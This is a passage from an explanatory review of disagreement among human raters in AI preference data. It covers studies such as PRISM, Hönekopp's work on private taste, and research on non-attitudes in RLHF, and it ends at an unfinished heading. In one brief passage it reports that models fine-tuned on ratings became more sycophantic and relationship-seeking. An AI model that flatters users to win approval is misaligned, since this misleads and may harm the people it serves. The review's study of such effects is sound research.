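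The bound follows from algebra (add and subtract D′(c), then apply the triangle inequality), so it holds for any raters and is not evidence that differences of purpose cause much disagreement. The context z can also be anything that affects a preference. Pitis and colleagues use whole user profiles as contexts in some of their experiments, so z covers lasting tastes as well as purposes.

### Pairs of answers that reverse

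To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of what they call reasonable preference reversals. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, and each context favours a different answer. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The other discusses pizzerias' sales and supply chains, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

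GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers, and was instructed to make the preference reverse. It then filtered out examples that failed this or other requirements. The dataset therefore can't show how often real preferences reverse, but it does show that a stated purpose can determine which answer people choose when the answers differ in ways relevant to that purpose. People who judged 100 examples without seeing the intended choice agreed with it 97% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 95% when it was a scenario.

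Models from 2024 used the context less reliably, and without it they could only guess. GPT-4 Turbo picked the intended answer 90% of the time when given the criterion, but only 75% when given the scenario. A scenario is closer to what a user might say about their purpose, but the model has to work out what it implies. Fine-tuning raised a small Mistral reward model's accuracy on the scenarios from 75% to 96%, though its training examples were produced in the same way as the test examples.

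Some models' choices changed little when the context conflicted with their usual preferences. When Pitis and colleagues asked for deliberately bad examples, a model should have reversed most of its choices. The smaller Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the response people had originally preferred in 70% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, compared with 39% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Their closest test of the view on real disagreements used 1,000 choices that visitors had made on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, and the other models used that guess to predict the choice. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8 points, with the fine-tuned model improving only from 77% to 78%. It reached 91% when GPT-4 was also shown which answer the visitor chose, but a context written with that information can reveal the choice. The gains without it may have been small because GPT-4 guessed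 the visitors' purposes badly, or because the purposes didn't matter much.

Recent models are better at taking a stated purpose into account, at least for pictures. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 301 cases that ask whether an image suits a particular purpose and audience. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model approves a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its cut and material. Claude Opus 5 answered 92% of the cases correctly, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. All the models built specially to assess the beauty of images scored below 30%. Always answering no would have scored about 60%, but these models answered yes far too often, and unreadable responses also counted as wrong. A model can evidently learn a lot about what makes a picture attractive without learning to judge whether the picture suits a purpose.

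### How far a stated purpose settles the matter

Hu and colleagues required each case to have a single correct answer and kept only 301 of 1,060 candidates. Other recent benchmarks also select for agreement. *PairPref* (2026) concerns assistants that remember a user's preferences and must decide when to apply them. Two annotators judged whether a preference applied in each of 400 situations and agreed on 99% of them. But the researchers had revised 112 of the situations beforehand, and deciding whether a preference applies is easier than choosing the better of two good answers.

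In *BenchPreS* (2026), three annotators judged whether an assistant should follow a remembered preference in a particular piece of writing, and the researchers kept only the unanimous cases. Some of the discarded cases involved unusual formatting in formal messages, which some annotators found easier to read and others found inappropriate. They disagreed even though they knew what the message was for. A longer description of the recipient might have settled the disagreement, but a supporter of this view can always say that more detail would settle whatever disagreement remains. The view is testable only if someone specifies in advance which details count as the purpose.

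People's inconsistency also limits how far a shared purpose can raise agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would be this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such people with the same purpose and tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a modest rise in agreement, like the one Malaviya and colleagues found, doesn't necessarily mean the context was unimportant.

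Their invented contexts may also have had a larger or smaller effect than real ones would. Someone who asks whether coffee is healthy may have one worry in mind, or none, and is unlikely to have preferences on nine different details. A rater who has to check a response against all nine is judging for a more demanding user than the one who wrote the query. Borlund's remedy was to include people's own needs for comparison. For chatbots, that would mean asking users what they wanted the answer for, then checking whether raters who have that information agree with each other and with the user.

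### Different questions about the same story

A rater's purpose also depends on the question the researcher asks. In a March 2026 study, *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng had 115 people each read one of 12 short stories that Gemini 3 Pro had written in surreal, melancholic, witty or clinical tones. Right after reading, they rated the story for creativity and for enjoyment. They then rated 11 of its features, such as plot, emotional impact and logic.

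Overall ratings of creativity and enjoyment correlated at 0.76, so people mostly enjoyed the stories they found creative. But when readers rated creativity again at the end, 16 of them put their story in the upper group for creativity and the lower group for enjoyment, while only 4 did the reverse. Sathya and colleagues grouped the features and estimated how much each group contributed to each rating. Novelty had a weight of 0.31 for creativity and about zero for enjoyment. Resonance, meaning how much the story moved readers or made them think, had the largest weight for both, at 0.42 for creativity and 0.51 for enjoyment.

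A developer who wants stories that people enjoy could therefore go wrong by training on ratings of creativity, and an instruction to pick the "better" story leaves raters to decide whether to judge creativity or enjoyment. The evidence is preliminary because the study did not go through peer review, it is correlational, and its more detailed results conflict with the grouped ones on whether emotional impact matters more for creativity or for enjoyment. Sathya and colleagues call the two ratings orthogonal, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.76.

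### Expectations as a rival explanation

Ratings can also depend on hidden context unrelated to purpose. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do the same three tasks, recreating a target image, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Each person used one of six GPT or Claude models after seeing a page that described it either accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one.

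Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The model's true capability affected the quality of the finished work, but its description had no detectable effect. People's opinions of the model improved when it exceeded their expectations and when they became more confident in working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change.

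That last result may partly reflect how hard quality was to measure, since noisy scores could hide a real effect. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. Participants also rated their general impression of a model rather than individual outputs.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards partly measures how well companies manage expectations. Their experiment supports this more directly for satisfaction surveys, where people know which model they are using, than for Arena, where the models are unnamed. The result gives people who collect training data a reason to record what raters have heard about a model, as well as what they want the output for. Two people who need the same sales message for the same job may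 still rate the assistant differently because one expected more.

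## The view that raters differ in taste and values

Suppose the developer tells all ten raters that the lake picture is for a living-room wall, and three of them still choose Y over Z. On this view, the three looked carefully and had the right use in mind. They simply prefer quieter pictures, and they would choose Y again next month. The formula for a rating now has to include the rater:

rating = how well the output suits this rater's tastes and values + error.

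If such differences are common, the split between Y and Z is information about the people a model will serve, and a majority vote discards it. Repeated ratings can show whether the differences last, but it is partly a moral judgment whether they are legitimate, meaning that nobody has made a mistake.

### From noise to an end in itself

Xu and colleagues describe how language technology researchers came to this view. Before the 1990s, experts labelled data for narrow tasks such as picking out names in a text, and researchers assumed that each item had one correct label. Later, crowdsourcing brought in many more raters, and tasks shifted towards social matters such as hate speech, where raters disagreed more. Xu and colleagues cite *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Aroyo and Welty on "seven myths" of human annotation, for the claim that such disagreement is often legitimate. In 2022 Plank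 called legitimate disagreement "human label variation" and urged researchers to treat it as a useful signal.

Treating variation in ratings as a signal means valuing it for some use, such as making a model more robust. Xu and colleagues go further and call the variation a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. They argue that chatbots now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, so the data that shapes them should reflect the range of human values, even if collecting it costs more. A developer who valued disagreement only for the information it carries would drop individual ratings once they stopped improving the model's predictions.

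### How much of taste is private

Psychologists who study beauty have measured how much people's tastes differ. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, criticised earlier researchers for concluding from reliable average ratings that people largely agree about attractive faces. The average of many people's ratings can be reliable even when the individuals hardly agree. If 80 judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10, the reliability of their average is still 0.90.

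Low agreement between two judges doesn't prove that their tastes differ, because each judge may be inconsistent. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, and each person's ratings a week apart also correlate at 0.40, then the two agree with each other as well as each agrees with their own earlier ratings, which means that everything stable in their ratings is shared.

Hönekopp therefore had every judge rate every face twice, one week apart, and split the ratings into parts:

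rating = average + shared view of the face + judge's leniency + judge's private taste for the face + error.

In his example, the average judge gives Peter, Paul and Mary 3, 4 and 5, while Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7 each time she is asked. Anne's extra liking for Mary is private taste because it recurs. If it had appeared in only one session, it would have counted as error. He then calculated

private share = variation from private taste / (variation from private taste + variation from the shared view).

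The private share was 0.49 when 31 judges rated 77 white faces, 0.56 when the faces and judges were Asian, Black and white, and 0.44 when 100 students rated 54 faces. So private and shared taste were about equally strong. These figures hold if a judge's leniency is only a habit of using the scale. If judges who give lower ratings really like the faces less, the private share rises to between 0.57 and 0.65. Hönekopp found some support for this second reading in his third experiment, where judges who gave lower ratings tended to spend less time looking at the faces.

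The result depended heavily on which faces he compared. The private share averaged 0.84 for faces of medium attractiveness and 0.35 for a mixture of the most and least attractive faces. It was lower in the mixed set because the shared differences were almost ten times larger there, while private taste hardly changed.

If the same is true of generated outputs, how subjective a task is will depend on which outputs are compared. People will mostly agree when one answer is off-topic, as in Hosking and colleagues' attention check. When both outputs come from good models, they will differ less in quality in ways that raters would agree on, so personal taste will decide more of the comparisons.

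People also agree more about some kinds of image than others. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces and landscapes with buildings and paintings. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated agreement from the 2018 data as the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for the outsides of buildings and 0.31 for artworks. According to Vessel and colleagues, people were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so the low agreement on art was not simply due to careless or random answers. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* also reports more agreement about faces than about abstract art.

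The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, suggested that tastes converge for faces and landscapes because these matter to most people in similar ways. Bruder and colleagues tested a version of this idea with singing. They had 62 people rate the same singers performing lullabies, pop and opera, and predicted that raters would agree most about lullabies, the most universal style, and least about opera. Instead, raters agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and least about pop. It is less clear why agreement differed between the styles.

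### When the average points the wrong way

Two raters with different tastes can both be well served by a model trained on their average ratings. Suppose both like vivid colour and sharp detail, but one cares more about colour and the other more about detail. A model that improves colour and detail will please them both. But if a third rater dislikes vivid colour, training on the average makes the pictures worse for that person.

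*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compares two models on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In the first, people share the same likes but give them different weights. In the second, a person's likes can also run opposite to the majority's. The first model was enough for faces, where only 1.6% of a set of 2,501 raters had tastes that pointed away from the average overall. For artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population between abstract and figurative work. Raters agreed less about jokes than about anything else in the comparison, but allowing for opposite likes improved predictions very little, so low agreement doesn't always mean opposite tastes.

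Higashi's models also predicted how people would rate pictures they had not yet judged. After the models were given 20 ratings from a new person, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.590 to 0.622 for faces, and the gain for artworks was about three times as large. Random errors would not have helped to predict new ratings, so this is good evidence that some of the differences between people are systematic. The gains are modest, though, and the average rating was still a strong predictor of individual ratings.

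The 28% figure varies with the group of raters. Far fewer people had reversed tastes when a different group rated the same artworks. The tastes Higashi estimated also did not correspond to the demographic details people reported. A developer who balances raters by age and gender may therefore still miss a large difference in taste.

### Taste in generated images

Studies of generated images also find some shared standards. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on seven criteria, including anatomy, style and overall quality. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was significantly above the chance level of 0 on every criterion. Much of their judgment could still reflect personal taste, and AI researchers are an unusual group of viewers.

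In *TASTE* (2026), professional designers judged graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria. They agreed more than people typically do in tasks of pure taste, but less than people do about the quality of photographs. The analysis also ruled out separate camps, such as one that consistently favours plain layouts and another that favours busy ones. Higashi similarly found that tastes in artworks varied along one continuous range, with people of reversed tastes at the far end. A developer who wants to serve different tastes may therefore not find a few distinct groups.

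Some evidence for a shared standard is weaker than it looks. *Statistical image properties predict aesthetic ratings in abstract paintings* reports that eight measurable properties of machine-made abstract images explained 50 to 69% of the variation in average ratings. Hönekopp's warning applies here because averaging the ratings had already removed most of the effect of private taste. The images also looked rather alike, which may have made a few properties unusually important.

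Measuring private taste requires many ratings from each person. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset of 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images from the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Each person rated 365 images on average. Models must predict what a particular person will think of an unseen image.

A rater's taste can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers thought the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. One rater is weak evidence, but a developer who relies on a person's taste staying the same may have to measure it again.

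### PRISM

Judging a chatbot's answer about abortion or religion involves values as well as taste. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The sample included groups chosen to resemble the UK and US populations.

Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. In all, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

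Nobody told PRISM's participants what a good answer was, which makes their ratings what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. An anonymous code links each rating to the participant's survey answers, so PRISM records some of the hidden context that an ordinary preference dataset omits.

In the survey, most people agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values. Ratings for that quality averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, compared with 14 to 16 for the other qualities.

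People from different groups sometimes raised different subjects. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. But people of different backgrounds also asked the same things. Those who asked whether God exists included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers when the prompts were effectively identical, so the choice of subject can't explain all the variation in preferences.

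The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and the topic of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in those where people could discuss anything, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral's model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people and found that rankings from samples of this size were noisy, with overall preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models.

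They then asked what would happen if one group chose a model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative samples, picked the model each group rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. Groups of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over tended to pick models that served everyone else less well.

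Good average results for a population can hide worse results for a minority. In the US sample, models picked by a group of 100 white participants did better for the whole population than models picked by a representative group of 100, but worse for people who were not white. The overall average improved because most of the population was white.

No model was the top choice more than half the time. The most popular model in the US sample was the top choice 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening answers, well above the 25% expected if people had no favourite.

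This doesn't mean that more than half the participants had a lasting preference for another model, since participants chose their own prompts and may have had different purposes. Their survey answers were only weakly related to what they valued in the conversations, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the choice of models and the design of the task may have hidden a connection.

### Hidden consensus in Malaysia

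A forced choice between two answers can't show whether a rater would have found both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants to mark each answer separately as acceptable or not. They chose Malaysia because its people differ in ethnicity, language, religion and region. They cite a 2024 survey of young people in which 49% favoured special privileges for Malays and other groups classed as indigenous, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

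The researchers collected topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to turn them into prompts about matters such as workplace language, religion and privacy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5-Nano and a Gemini model each wrote one answer, labelled A, B or C, that was meant to agree, disagree or take a balanced position.

The answers did not always take the intended positions and sometimes took similar, cautious ones instead. Three people judged each prompt's answers and gave a short reason for each judgment. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

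For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the answers that a single-winner rule would discard "hidden consensus", and argue that they reflect different but coherent cultural, historical or practical frames.

The count needs a baseline, because raters accepted most answers. The following calculation is the present author's own and does not come from the study. Raters accepted 625 of 963 answers, a rate of p = 0.649. If every acceptance were independent and had this probability, the chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

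q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.717.

The chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers reach this majority would be

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.80.

That is about 86 of the 107 prompts, and the study found 85. Other counts are also close to what independent acceptances would give:

| Number of prompts | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least two answers with majority support | 85 | 86 |
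| Exactly one answer with majority support | 21 | 18 |
| No answer with majority support | 1 | 2 |
| At least two answers accepted by all three raters | 23 | 20 |

The match means that the 79% would be about the same whether or not cultural frames explained which answers people accepted. It doesn't mean that people accepted answers at random, and each person may have had good reasons.

Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants were accepting answers indiscriminately. They found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to accept ones with majority support. But the same result would appear if raters accepted answers independently of one another, since each accepted answer would have the same chance of being accepted by another rater.

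A better test would be whether people who share a background accept the same answers more often than people who don't. The study was too small for this, since several ethnic groups had only one participant each, and it assigned prompts without regard to background. Participants' written reasons offer some direct evidence. They accepted one discarded answer because it interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Chua and colleagues present such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

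The study shows that many prompts have several acceptable answers, which picking a single winner hides. How much this matters to users is less clear. Someone who accepts all three answers loses little if the model learns only one. People who find the winning answer unacceptable lose more, but the number of discarded answers doesn't measure how many such people there are.

### Facts and safety

A model's behaviour should not reflect every disagreement among raters. Suppose three of ten raters prefer an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. They may have read it carefully and may choose it again next month, but consistent raters can still be wrong. Treating their choice as a valid perspective could get someone hurt.

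Xu and colleagues reply that they want to preserve legitimate variation, not error, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A careful rater with a false belief about medicine is an especially hard case, because the mistake is neither a slip nor a misunderstood instruction.

Comparing how well people agree with each other and with themselves gives a rough guide to how far they share a standard. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.79 between people and 0.87 when the same person rated them again. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. People evidently share a standard for gender much more than for dominance. But the comparison can't reveal an error that everyone shares, or show that a minority with a stable view is wrong.

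Some disputes about facts arise because people interpret the question differently. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, while Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A majority vote for one date would discard a date that is correct under another reading, and a good answer can explain both.

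Preferences about safety and values are harder to sort. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. Some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can harm users. Some wanted a model that argues against "woke" views, while others wanted neutrality. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about such disagreements before deciding how to combine people's preferences.

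Developers can record a view without making a model act on it. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. Developers could train separate reward models for raters with different tastes in pictures, but they may still need one rule about dangerous doses. They could apply that rule to everyone and keep the three dissenting ratings on file. If those three raters turned out to be doctors thinking of patients under hospital supervision, the record would help developers revise the rule. The raters would need to give their reasons, as judges do and the Malaysian participants did, because a vote alone doesn't explain why they disagreed.

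## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

Suppose the developer asks the ten raters about the lake pictures again a month later. Two of the three who chose Y now choose Z, and two of the seven who chose Z now choose Y. The vote is still seven to three for Z, but four people have changed sides. On this view, many raters have no settled preference between two outputs until somebody asks, and they could answer differently on another day or if the question were worded differently.

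Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Standard training assumes that each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. People who want models to serve varied tastes usually assume this too, since a separate reward model for each rater is useful only if that rater has a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect most raters to have a stable preference when one output is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of political neutrality, harm or emotional support, where raters may have to weigh values on matters they have never considered.

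### Opinions formed on the spot

The idea comes from research on opinion surveys. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one time to another. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Later researchers suggested that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found that a survey's results can change dramatically when it offers "I don't know" as an option, which a forced choice between Y and Z does not.

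Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. In some experiments, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher value on a numerical scale. A developer who derives comparisons from scores could therefore record the opposite of what the rater would have chosen directly. Wording also affects choices, so people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

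The political scientist Zaller described the process as a kind of sampling. Suppose a rater could think of ten things about the lake pictures, seven in favour of Z and three in favour of Y, and chooses based on the first one that comes to mind. This rater would pick Z about seven times in ten. Each answer reflects something the rater really likes, but a single answer doesn't reliably predict their next choice.

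### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | Very different ratings of the same item, where there is little reason to have a preference | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a preference while answering | Ratings that change with wording or context, where several standards could apply | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
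| Measurement artifact: the task or the rater's attention failed | Ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the rating reflects the rater's values or tastes | Ratings that stay stable over time and across wordings and fit the rater's behaviour and other attitudes | Train on it, and keep differences between raters |

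Asking raters the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal whether they understand it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so their ratings look like genuine preferences even though they measure different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the question, or testing statistically whether it works the same way in different groups.

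A developer might reply that the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for inconsistent raters, since it predicts the probability of each choice. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, because someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But they argue that the formula does not distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the order of the pictures.

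In the lake example, suppose that four of the ten raters had no opinion. If they picked at random, about two chose Z and two chose Y, so the six raters with an opinion preferred Z by about five to one. The random answers made Z's lead look smaller than it was, but they did not favour either picture. If all four instead clicked the first picture, and that was Z, then the other six were evenly split and Z's whole lead came from its position on the screen. Adding raters would not remove this bias towards the first picture, because raters share it.

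### Repeated answers in PRISM

Most preference datasets contain too few repeated items to show how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, the dataset of international participants' conversations with chatbots, because some people in it had rated similar material more than once. They searched for pairs of near-identical prompts from the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In one case, someone wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100.

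More than half of the 136 pairs are not evidence of inconsistency, because in 71 of them the model's answers were different, and people should be free to score different answers differently. The other 65 pairs had the same answer, and in 44 of these it also came from the same model. The 683 pairs presumably include different answers too, so the 20% is not the rate at which people changed their score for the same text. An appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. Many of these may also be different answers to one message, since PRISM's participants normally scored at least two answers each time.

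Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 closest matches by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. They called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified another case as an artifact because the person gave 91 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt and 50 to the same answer elsewhere.

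These proportions describe only cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, they do not mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a reason to prefer one score. When they could think of none for a greeting, they called the ratings non-attitudes, but some people do care whether a chatbot's greeting sounds warm or mechanical. The researchers also cite the 18 cases with generic content, all non-attitudes, as evidence for their categories, but they had used generic content to help assign that category.

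Scores in PRISM may also have depended on the other answers shown, because Kirk and colleagues displayed up to four opening answers side by side. A person could score a greeting 100 beside three worse ones and 10 beside three better ones without changing their opinion of it. They could also have used the scores mainly to choose which model would continue the conversation. In either case the score is unstable, but the person's ranking of the answers may be stable, and comparisons derived from the scores would preserve that ranking.

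After the opening message, participants scored two answers from the same model at each turn. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be pairs that appeared together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions. In one case, a person thanked the model for its advice, and the reply mentioned tips on investing money. The person gave this reply scores of 100 and 50. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two conversations, but a model could easily produce the same polite reply twice in one turn. The person might then have moved only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the developer should fix the interface rather than conclude that the rater had no preference.

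### Equivalent requests in PluriHarms

The other test used a dataset introduced in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which people in the US rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The task differs from ordinary preference rating because they rated prompts rather than a model's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, since nobody rated the same prompt twice. This gave them 673 pairs of scores from 100 raters. In 240 of these (35.7%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs should receive different scores. For example, they considered a request for a graphic story about cruelty to a cat more harmful than a request for a milder one. About 106 of the 240 results counted as inconsistent came from raters who scored the worse prompt more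 than 15 points higher, which was correct by the researchers' own criteria.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. About 71% of the scores for these pairs differed by no more than 15 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. The results varied greatly from pair to pair:

| Topic of the two prompts | Mean harm scores | Scores differing by more than 30 points |
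|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters were consistent about the Goldman Sachs questions, which almost everyone found harmless. One rater gave one reactor prompt a score of 100 and the other a 0. The raters as a group also found one of these prompts about 15 points more harmful than the other, so the difference in wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

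Some raters may have noticed a real difference, though. One of the app prompts asks how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps without that reassurance. In another pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a statement of safe intent as a good reason to give a lower harm score. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen the result. They also have no figure for how much scores would have changed if the wording had stayed the same, so it is hard to say how much of the 16.7% is due to wording and how much to ordinary variation.

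The wording of the instructions can also affect ratings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which ten experienced freelancers rated items under reworded instructions. Human agreement had a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the effect of rewording was about 0.07. The paper also cites an earlier study in which rewording lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. These effects are modest, and a developer who chose experienced raters and gave them clear instructions might see little of the instability in the reactor example.

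### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels that a developer would train on. For each rater and each kind of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores for that kind of harm / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores.

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores for one kind of prompt, such as privacy prompts, vary as much as a random selection of their scores. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half did. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

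The ratio is based on a person's scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same prompt, so careful raters can have a high one. Suppose one person scores five prompts about weapons 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100. Another scores them 40, 60, 80, 95 and 100, because some ask about museum pieces and others ask for building instructions. The variances are 6 and 500. If the expected variance for each person is 600, their ratios are 0.01 and 0.83. The second person counts as much less consistent but may have read the prompts more carefully. The first person also gave higher scores, so the link between consistency and strictness could partly come from how the ratio works.

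The detailed results also make the 18.6% figure less impressive. Labels changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some labels would probably change however the raters were divided, because any two groups of people differ a little. The researchers could have estimated how many by dividing the raters at random.

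Removing the less consistent raters can change labels without improving them. These raters were more permissive, and some may have thought carefully and concluded that many of the prompts were harmless. The labels would become stricter because people with a particular view had been excluded, which researchers who value disagreement want to prevent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a trained reward model. Developers also couldn't easily screen raters in advance, because demographic details, political views and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency.

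### Evidence of lasting preferences

PRISM's ratings evidently recorded more than passing reactions, because models trained on them appealed to the same people two years later. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back, and the 530 who took part talked with four models without knowing which was which. They preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM's ratings to the original Llama model and to a model that had only a written description of the participant.

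The preferences the models learned seem to have been mostly ones that people shared. A model adapted to each participant's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings. This could mean that few individual preferences lasted, or that each person had given too few ratings for the model to learn them. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more eager to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short evaluations, but the researchers warn that the traits may do harm over time.

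Raters can also disagree with each other while remaining consistent themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were overall, and agreement between them was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37). But their judgments were highly stable when they saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, so chance can't explain most of the disagreement. People may, however, find it easier to be consistent when judging similarity than when choosing the better answer.

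How strongly a rater prefers an answer may also help to show which choices will last, but a record of only wins and losses leaves this out. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people also said whether the answer they preferred was "slightly better" or "much better". The "slightly better" choices were less consistent, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" ones to test models.

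### A better assistant that people rated as less helpful

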